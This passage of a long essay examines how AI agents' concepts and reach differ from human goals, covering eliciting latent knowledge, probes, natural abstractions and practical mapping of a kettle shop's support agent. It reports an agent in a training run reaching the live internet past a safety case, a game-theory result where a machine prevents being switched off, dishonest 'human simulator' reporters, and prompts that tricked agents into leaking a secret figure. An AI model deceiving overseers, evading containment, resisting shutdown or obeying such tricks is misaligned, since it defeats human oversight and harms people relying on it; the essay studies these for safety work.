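A critical reply at the foot of the page argues that all this is an artefact of the example. The critic says the diamond goal is so simple that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which is obviously a dead end. An agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could relearn it the same way after a change in its physics, and more likely its beliefs about the word would adjust automatically. This is a good objection, and it has become stronger since language models arrived. They learned the word "diamond" from people who understood diamonds at many different levels, and nobody had to give them a list of atoms. The critic accepts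 that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is still a problem. Even if a model knows what people mean by a word, its goal may not refer to the same thing.

### Values that depend on things nobody observes

The mismatch can also start on the human side. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People care about things they will never observe, such as the happiness of strangers.
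2. They want those things to be true, and wouldn't be satisfied by merely believing them.
3. The things they care about, such as people and trees, are mostly *latent variables*, which a person's model of the world infers from sights and sounds.
4. Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. A person could care about the happiness of ghosts.
5. So an AI that is supposed to satisfy a person's values first has to work out what, if anything, those latent variables correspond to in the world.

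If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly, but the things the person values may not be defined in a better model.

In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that the person wants genocide kept out of the news. The judging described in the last section could have led to the same kind of mistake, because the judges saw too little of the agent's work.

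Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead wouldn't solve the problem. People can't work out all the consequences of a complicated action, and some actions don't fit into their model at all. Someone living before modern biology, for example, couldn't have reasoned about genetic engineering. Watching what people do is also limited, because we can't learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of someone those choices never affect.

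The first three steps of the argument are hard to deny. The ghost example is less troubling than it seems, because people who stop believing in ghosts usually stop worrying about them. Wentworth also thinks that some latent variables refer to something. Trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps to predict the next.

A reviewer commenting below the essay objects that Wentworth treats a person as having one fixed model of the world. People learn, so they are better described as starting with many hypotheses and changing how much they believe each one. The reviewer suggests a loose basic model that contains the things a person values but leaves open much of how those things behave. Each detailed hypothesis then comes with a map from its states to those of the loose model, so the person's values apply whichever hypothesis is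 right.

This is de Blanc's U ∘ φ, except that the maps exist before any crisis. That is an improvement, but somebody still has to supply the maps, as well as a loose model that can never change. The reviewer also wants the AI to share the person's starting beliefs, so that using it is rational from that person's point of view. It isn't obvious how such an AI could outperform someone who already acts well on those beliefs. The reviewer answers that the AI has better inputs and outputs, including a computer it can program. On this view, part of the apparent difference in concepts is a difference in what the AI and the person can observe and do.

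### The vault and the two reporters

If an AI's model does contain the answer to a human question, people might train the AI to give it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), discusses the problem of how to do this. They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a possible plan is carried out. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans that lead to videos they like.

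Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a robber replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show.

So the designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people know the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it in human terms. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

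| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy robber takes it | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A skilled robber takes it and fools the camera | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, because people can't label the third correctly. Both reporters get those cases right, so they have the same training error and the data don't favour the honest one. If people sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and gets a lower training error than the honest reporter.

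Christiano and colleagues look for better training data by inventing a strategy and then trying to break it. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the results using inside knowledge. If the operator could exploit any of a hundred software flaws, an ordinary observer might miss the one the operator chose. But training could produce a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter would do well in training and still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows.

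AI assistants could teach people that physics, though perhaps not as fast as the vault's AI learns it. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. In the worst case, that model has nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and people who used it would no longer know how to answer the question.

The designers could also penalise dishonest reporters for how they work. A penalty on complexity counts against a human simulator, which needs a whole model of human reasoning. However, the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's model grows, while the human simulator stays the same size, so the penalty can end up favouring the simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought penalising the amount of computation was more promising, but left the question open. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for varied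 answers, since a human simulator would give the same answer for every hidden event that looks the same on camera. A dishonest reporter can get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video.

These counterexamples show that a strategy can fail, but not how likely it is to. Christiano and colleagues deliberately judged strategies by whether they could fail, because they fear that methods that work on today's AI will break down as AI improves. They also considered only clear cases, in which a diamond is plainly there or not, and left out borderline cases like the ones people find troubling about chimpanzees. They were unsure whether matching the two ontologies made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

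### Getting models to report what they know

In 2021, some researchers hoped for significant progress within a year on eliciting a model's latent knowledge. In 2026, Anthropic still listed this among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, but researchers have now run experiments on related problems with real language models.

The most encouraging is by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, who got models to label data without human labels. Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set the score

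U = αP − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct, and α sets the balance between them. The method starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or changes one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones, both on questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to maths problems. In another test, the model judged which of two blog posts a man had written and was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. The model was using a human category, but it evidently picked up signs that the annotators missed.

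Wen and colleagues also devised a test that their method couldn't pass. They secretly preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. This shows that the method finds whatever concept the model already associates with the question, which may not be the one the questioner has in mind. It is hardly a failure of intelligence, since the preference was hidden from the model.

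*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how elicitation can go wrong with ordinary concepts such as truth and political leaning. The researchers asked whether statements were factually correct, using statements that also had a political label. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In maths problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding stray punctuation usually reduced it by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that agreement is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

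They also tested the methods on a task similar to the vault, which was to spot malicious computer commands after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. A method trained instead on easy labelled questions about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a large model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. When they mixed maths problems with political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

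These tests used versions of Llama 3.1, which are well behind the best models of 2026, so the figures may be out of date. But the underlying problem remains, because people most need these methods where they have no correct answers to check the results against, and they may not notice when a method finds the wrong concept.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to behave as if it knew that the user was a woman while denying that it knew. The best way to uncover the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. This is useful when a model hides what it knows, but the secret was a fact that any person would understand. If the model had no concept that matched the auditor's question, a more honest answer wouldn't help much.

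*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) targets the human simulator more directly. It trains a model with evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. In use, the model is supposed to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This makes clever use of what the model knows about human judges, but no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so this method too relies on the model extending the pattern as people hope.

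### Do capable models end up with the same concepts?

Ontology mismatch would matter much less if all capable learners tended to arrive at roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and others argue that they do, under the name *natural abstractions*. On this view, a concept such as "tree" helps almost anyone who lives among trees make predictions, so people and AI systems should both learn it.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, is sympathetic to the idea but criticizes its examples. Researchers often use dogs, trees and volumes of gas but seldom friendship or loyalty, which are closer to what people want an AI to care about. The essay proposes a list of concepts to work through, from balls and oranges, through a dog called Fido, to monogamy and consciousness. It is a research plan and contains no results.

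The replies add some awkward cases. One points out that chairs look very different from one another and have in common mainly that one person can sit on them. Another asks whether someone who sets a trap for ants is being dishonest. Most people would say no, because they don't communicate with ants as they do with each other. The commenter worries that a far more intelligent AI could think of people the way people think of ants. It would then apply the human concept of honesty correctly, but only to its equals.

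There is more data on whether models represent things in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. To test it, researchers can give a vision model a set of photos and a language model the matching captions. For each photo, they find the ten other photos that the vision model represents most similarly. They then find the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to that photo's caption, and count how many of them belong to the ten photos.

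Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of the reported similarity could be due to chance. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 pictures with captions. To find out what chance alone produces, they shuffled the captions and measured the similarity again. A calibrated score counts only the excess over a threshold τ that random pairings rarely exceed:

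calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (maximum score − τ), or 0 if that is negative

If the raw score were 0.40, the threshold 0.25 and the maximum 1, the calibrated score would be 0.20.

The correction matters because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and bigger models have more layers, which gives them more chances of a lucky match. Bigger models also represent each picture with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated models. After calibration, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the distances between pictures, but stayed at about 0.85 for a measure that counts shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart everything is.

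That conclusion may be too narrow. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the loss of the trend can come from calibrating the best match over all layers. In one family of models, this calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, using the original study's data preparation, the trend in the measure of overall distances kept its direction after calibration. They regard convergence at the larger scale as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also notes that the competing measures differ both in scale and in what they compare.

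Models do seem to converge in some way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this "overwhelming", but says there is no agreement on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and warns that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation.

Even strong convergence on these measures would give limited reassurance to someone writing a goal, because goals often depend on fine distinctions. Any sensible model should place a photo of a diamond close to a photo of a good fake, and a ticket from a satisfied customer close to one from a customer who gave up. The measures also show less agreement when the comparison gets finer. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses when researchers use many more pictures but still count only a few neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute this at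 least partly to scale, because the nearest neighbours in a larger set are much more alike.

Another reason to expect language models to share human concepts is that they learned from human writing. The results of Wen and colleagues support this, since their models had evidently learned something close to the human ideas of truth and correct arithmetic before anyone labelled an example. However, passing a test meant for people is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in familiar ways, and examiners write questions to catch those misunderstandings. A model that misunderstands the concept in some other way could answer every question correctly, so examiners would have to test for mistakes that no student makes.

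### Concepts from a chess program

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is a good test of both views because it learned by playing against itself, with no human games to study and no reward for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time in training when its knowledge of openings was also developing fast. This is some of the best evidence for natural abstractions, since AlphaZero couldn't have learned the concepts from human text.

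AlphaZero also has concepts that people lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new concepts from its internal representations without knowing in advance what they were looking for (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They then taught these to four grandmasters using positions that illustrated each concept, and all four improved at solving such positions, according to the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. The preprint describes AlphaZero as having knowledge that people lack but can grasp.

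The experiment can't fully support the second half of that description. The method searched for concepts that were both new and teachable, so it would have missed any that nobody could learn. The pupils were also four of the world's best players, who aren't typical learners. The experiment does show that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, which is encouraging for anyone who has to check an agent's work.

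Chess also favours agreement between human and machine concepts, because people and AlphaZero have the same board, moves and definition of winning. Even so, the program learned both familiar concepts and new ones. Similarly, a shop's support agent might share nearly all of the staff's concepts but use one they don't have to decide when to close a ticket.

### What interpretability adds to behavioural tests

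Behaviour on cases that people can check won't distinguish a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, from a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues therefore think that information beyond behaviour is probably necessary. *Interpretability* researchers could provide it by studying what goes on inside a model, much as physiologists record from a bee's eye.

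Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from the internal activity of models that had given wrong ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested a truth probe on models in their normal chat format. The probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time in Qwen 3 8B.

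That paper contains a hopeful result for the vault. The researchers trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods that they didn't. Its direction was almost completely different from the truth probe's. So the model seems to represent what people believed separately from what is true, which is the distinction between the two reporters. But these were old mistakes, and people have since written about them at length. In the vault, no person has noticed the truth, so the model's training data can't include an account of it. The paper also warns that its truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

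Asking a model questions can reveal more than looking inside it. In tests by Cywiński and colleagues, tools that read the model's internal activity consistently helped auditors find the secret, according to a summary from MATS, a training programme for AI researchers. Writing the start of the model's reply for it helped more.

Interpretability has a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. A paired-state test, like von Frisch's grey papers, can reveal only the differences the tester thinks of. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's internal activity instead, and found distinctions that no chess player would have known to test.

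A probe can still mislead in the way receptors do. If researchers can read "the kettle still leaks" from the support agent's internal state, the agent has that information, but it may be using something else to decide when to close tickets. To find out, they would have to change the internal signal and see whether the agent's decisions change too.

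## Can the mapping be done before the goals are set?

The kettle shop already cared about refunds, so it tested whether its agent could tell a completed refund from a failed one, but not whether it could tell a blue kettle from a green one. The shop evidently had goals in mind before it mapped anything, so the advice to map first and set goals afterwards looks a little confused.

### What an anemone is to a hungry crab

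Uexküll would have sympathised with this objection. His 1934 book describes how hermit crabs in different states respond to a sea anemone. A crab that has lost the anemones from its shell plants the new one there for protection, a crab that has lost its shell tries to crawl inside the anemone, and a starved crab eats it. Uexküll concluded that the anemone is a different thing in the crab's world each time. *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) explains that for Uexküll an Umwelt contains signs for action as well as perception, so an animal directly perceives an object as something it can use in a certain way. On that view, nobody can list the objects in a crab's world without knowing what the crab needs.

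The best reply relies on the thinner sense of Umwelt, which leaves out experience. The crab's hunger changes what it does with the anemone, but presumably not whether its eyes can detect one. Similarly, the shop's ticket tool returns the same fields whether the shop wants to spend less on refunds or keep customers happy. The shop can therefore list the agent's inputs and permissions first, and decide which matter once it has a draft goal.

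The inventory can be done before the goals are set, but it is the easy half of the map. It wouldn't reveal that the agent can't tell whether a problem is solved, because "solved" isn't a field in any database and nobody would notice it was missing until a draft goal mentioned it. The tests also need a goal of some kind. Von Frisch couldn't show that bees see blue until he gave them sugar for finding it. But a test's goal can be temporary, so the workable order is an inventory, a draft goal, tests, and then the final goal.

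### Actions that nobody can list

The support agent's four tools are easy to list. If the shop adds a command line, a complete list becomes impractical. There are about 10³⁹ possible 20-character commands, and although most are nonsense, nobody can go through them all to find the ones that aren't. The agent can also send customers any message, and they may then do things that it has no tool for.

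The shop can still limit the effects of all those commands at once. If the account that the agent uses can pay out at most £500 a day, no program it writes can pay out more from that account, however clever the program is. A tester can then trap the agent's reach between two lists that people can actually write:

D ⊆ R ⊆ P

Here D is what the agent has done in tests, R is its true reach, and P is everything its permissions allow. More testing enlarges D, and tighter permissions shrink P. Anything in P but not in D may or may not be in R, so the shop should record it as unknown.

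Each permission has to cover totals as well as single steps. Suppose refunds over £50 need a manager's approval. Ten refunds of £49 to the same customer would all pass that rule, though no manager would have agreed to the £490 total. Agents that work for longer have more opportunities to do this kind of thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. In limited internal use, it failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

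The second half of the formula also holds only if the permissions work, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to be there. It fails for persuasion too, because a customer has permissions of their own. The shop can control whom the agent writes to and which of its promises to honour, but it can't limit what somebody does after reading a message. I don't think that part of the objection has a neat answer.

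### A map can be wrong from the start

On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a search task in one of OpenAI's training runs reached a public chatbot on the live internet. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are under control. OpenAI had in effect written down a limit on what the agent could reach, but that limit was wrong.

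OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its monitoring had worked better than its barriers. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

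During the pause, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocks. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred internet access for frontier training when training resumed. OpenAI also has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control fails, the output stops anyway.

OpenAI then had its strongest models try to break through the new barriers. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that this used hundreds of billions of tokens and found real weaknesses, which OpenAI began fixing. Complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. OpenAI also accepts that future models may find weaknesses that are unknown today. An agent's reach can therefore grow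 when its model is upgraded, even if its tools stay the same.

Companies also change an agent's reach on purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, a model that staff use in their daily work can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, and then relies more on monitoring and the model's own alignment. It requires a safety review of the model and the safeguards before each move between stages.

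The best reply to the objection, which those reviews suggest, is to date every map, tie it to one model, harness and set of permissions, and decide in advance which changes invalidate it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". On a much smaller scale, a kettle shop can rerun its paired-state tests overnight whenever a supplier updates the model, because the tests are programs.

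An outdated map can still do harm that a missing one doesn't, because people rely on it. For example, Anthropic's testers told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. The sensible precaution is to pair every claim that the agent can't do something with a way to notice if it does.

### Goals that might not need a map

Some researchers would leave the goal partly open instead of trying to get it right in advance. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities for what the person might want and updates them as it watches the person act. Because it is unsure what the person wants, it often has a reason to ask them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this setup in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

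Suppose the shop's agent thinks that a large refund is equally likely to be worth 6 points to the shop or −4. Issuing it is worth 1 point on average. If the agent first asks a member of staff who knows which case it is, the refund goes ahead only when it's worth 6, and the average rises to 3. In general, if U is the value of an action and doing nothing is worth 0, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

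The left side is the value of asking somebody who knows U, and the right side is the value of deciding without asking.

But the staff may not know. Suppose that the refund is worth −4 when it freezes the customer's account, and that staff have never heard about the freezes. They will approve every refund, and asking is worth 1 point, no better than not asking. If Y is what the staff can see, asking is worth

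E[max(E[U | Y], 0)]

which lies somewhere between the two sides of the inequality above. How useful it is for the agent to ask therefore depends on what the staff can perceive. Things get worse if the agent knows something they don't. Garber and colleagues showed in 2024 that a machine in an assistance game can then do best by preventing even a perfectly rational person from switching it off.

The standard version of the game also begins with a list of states, a list of actions for each player and the probabilities of what follows. The theory assumes that somebody has already made this map. Assistance games are a good way to handle uncertainty about what people want, but they don't solve the problem of finding out what the agent can see or do.

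Broad written principles seem a better way to avoid mapping, since "be honest with customers" applies whatever tools an agent has, but guidance that relies on them may still include some. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic favours good judgement over detailed rules but also describes Claude's limits. Compared with a human professional, Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, understand the broader situation or remember earlier conversations. It also often lacks options that people take for granted, such as pausing to consult a colleague. Anthropic infers that Claude may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high.

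So Anthropic did some mapping, at the level of Claude in general. That is probably as much as a document for millions of different uses can contain. The word "often" is needed because some agents built on Claude do have memory or a colleague to ask. The document can't cover the fact that refunds over £50 freeze accounts at one particular shop, so the shop has to find that out and tell the agent.

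A simpler alternative is to write the goal, watch what goes wrong and fix it. For a shop that sells kettles, this may well be the right choice for most things. A badly worded email does little harm, and a week of real tickets will reveal problems that no tester would have thought of. It is a poor choice where one mistake does lasting damage, or where nobody would notice the mistake. Nobody would notice the frozen accounts, for example, at least until customers started to complain.

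### Fitting the agent's reach to the task

Designers can also reverse the order by starting with the task and giving the agent only the access it needs for that task. Computer security specialists have called this *least privilege* since the 1970s. It makes the mapping easier because there is less that the agent can perceive and affect.

Bentley and colleagues ran a simple test of the perceptual side. They wrote a fictional secret report about a pandemic with a mortality rate of 100% and had agents adapt it for five audiences, from heads of state to the general public. In a conventional design built with the AutoGen framework, all the agents shared one conversation. In the other design, one set of agents rewrote the report for each audience, and a second set worked only with the rewritten versions.

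The researchers then tried to trick the agent that served the public into revealing the mortality rate. They ran each trick 30 times on each design. In the conventional design, the agent leaked the rate 37% of the time when they told it to disclose the rate to medical personnel, 63% when they told it the information was no longer secret, and 83% when they told it the rate was now marked for public release. The agent that saw only the public version never leaked the rate.

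The 83% is interesting because the agent's instructions allowed it to release information marked for the public. It had no way to check whether anyone had changed the marking, so it took the questioner's word. Its rule depended on a fact it couldn't perceive, and a fairly basic map would have shown that.

The zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the second agent never received the figure, so the tricks hardly tested it. The runs did test whether the agents that rewrote the report kept the figure out of the public version. They succeeded all 30 times, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. Those agents read the whole secret report, and Bentley and colleagues accept that hidden instructions in a document could still mislead an agent. The runs also used a single scenario and GPT-4o, which is much older than the best models of 2026 and may be easier to trick.

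A restricted view can also be false. In the secret report, the disease is resistant to every existing vaccine, but the printed example of the public version describes vaccination efforts as a priority. The version for medical staff misstates a prediction that 85% of the world's population will die as a prediction that 85% "could be affected". An agent that could see only one of these versions would repeat its error in good faith and have no way to discover it.

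Limiting what an agent can affect is also risky, because an agent with too few tools may face a task it can't do. Impossible tasks probably contributed to the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. But when the task is narrow and well understood, limiting the agent's reach seems better than mapping a broad reach and hoping a careful goal covers it. The shop would still have to test that the limits hold.

### What official documents ask for

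The word "affordances" in European AI policy is linked to Uexküll's work on the tick. Feiten traces the idea that animals perceive objects as offering actions from Uexküll to ecological psychology, where it became known by that name. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists a model's affordances, along with its capabilities and propensities, as possible sources of large-scale risk. Affordances include the model's access to tools, and the code treats the level of human oversight as a related factor. Companies that sign the code commit to describing the affordances of their most advanced models, at a high level, in reports to the EU's AI Office.

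This is a real step towards mapping, but the code mostly covers how extra access could make a model dangerous, and much less what a model fails to perceive. It also applies to the company that makes the model, which can't know the kettle shop's refund limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the EU's AI Act, applies to released models. It applies to internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that they might get around oversight.

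Companies also publish *system cards* with the results of capability and safety tests when they release a model. These tests use the company's own setups, so the shop would learn something about the model but very little about its support agent.

The AI Agent Index is the closest thing to a public collection of maps. For its first edition, published in 2025, Casper and colleagues catalogued 67 systems, with entries for what each could observe and which actions it could take. They relied on public information and developers' replies, so the entries describe the systems' interfaces rather than what tests showed they could perceive or affect. A later edition covered 30 agents in more detail and reported that only four had their own system card.

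### A procedure

A team that wanted to put all this into practice could work through seven steps:

1. Take an inventory of everything that reaches the model, and of its tools, credentials, spending limits and contacts. The output is a dated list for one model in one harness. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that the list has to specify the harness.
2. Write a draft goal, and mark each fact it depends on and each change it requires. This produces a short list to check against Letier and van Lamsweerde's five conditions. A proof supports this step, though it is only as good as the lists of what the agent monitors and controls.
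3. Test the marked items with paired copies of the agent's world, and look for effects that the agent can't detect. The output is a table of results with the number of runs behind each. The method has a good record with bees, but the evidence for AI agents comes from related experiments, such as taking tools away.
4. Find out what the judge can see, whether the judge is a person or a program. The team ends up with a list of different outcomes that look the same to that judge. Lang and colleagues support this with proofs and small experiments, and the robot hand is a real case.
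5. Change the goal, the agent's reach or both. The output is a revised goal, a revised set of permissions and a list of assumptions that somebody has to keep checking. Bentley and colleagues provide narrow support for restricting what an agent sees. Software engineers have long experience of repairing goals, but little in the way of controlled evidence.
6. Give the agent an approved way to stop, and test it on a mixture of possible and impossible tasks. This yields two rates, for stopping when it should and finishing when it can. Several experiments show that agents often carry on with impossible tasks. The evidence that a better harness fixes this on new tasks is weak.
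7. Put the agent to work with limits on totals and with monitoring, and record what remains unknown and which changes will trigger a repeat. The output is a log that people can compare with the map. The main evidence is OpenAI's September incident, in which monitoring caught a false assumption about reach.

A small shop could reasonably do the first two steps in an afternoon and save the rest for goals that involve money or customers' accounts.

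No study has compared goals set after mapping an agent with goals set without mapping it first. Bentley and colleagues compared two designs rather than two ways of arriving at a goal, and the evidence for the other steps comes from separate experiments on different agents.
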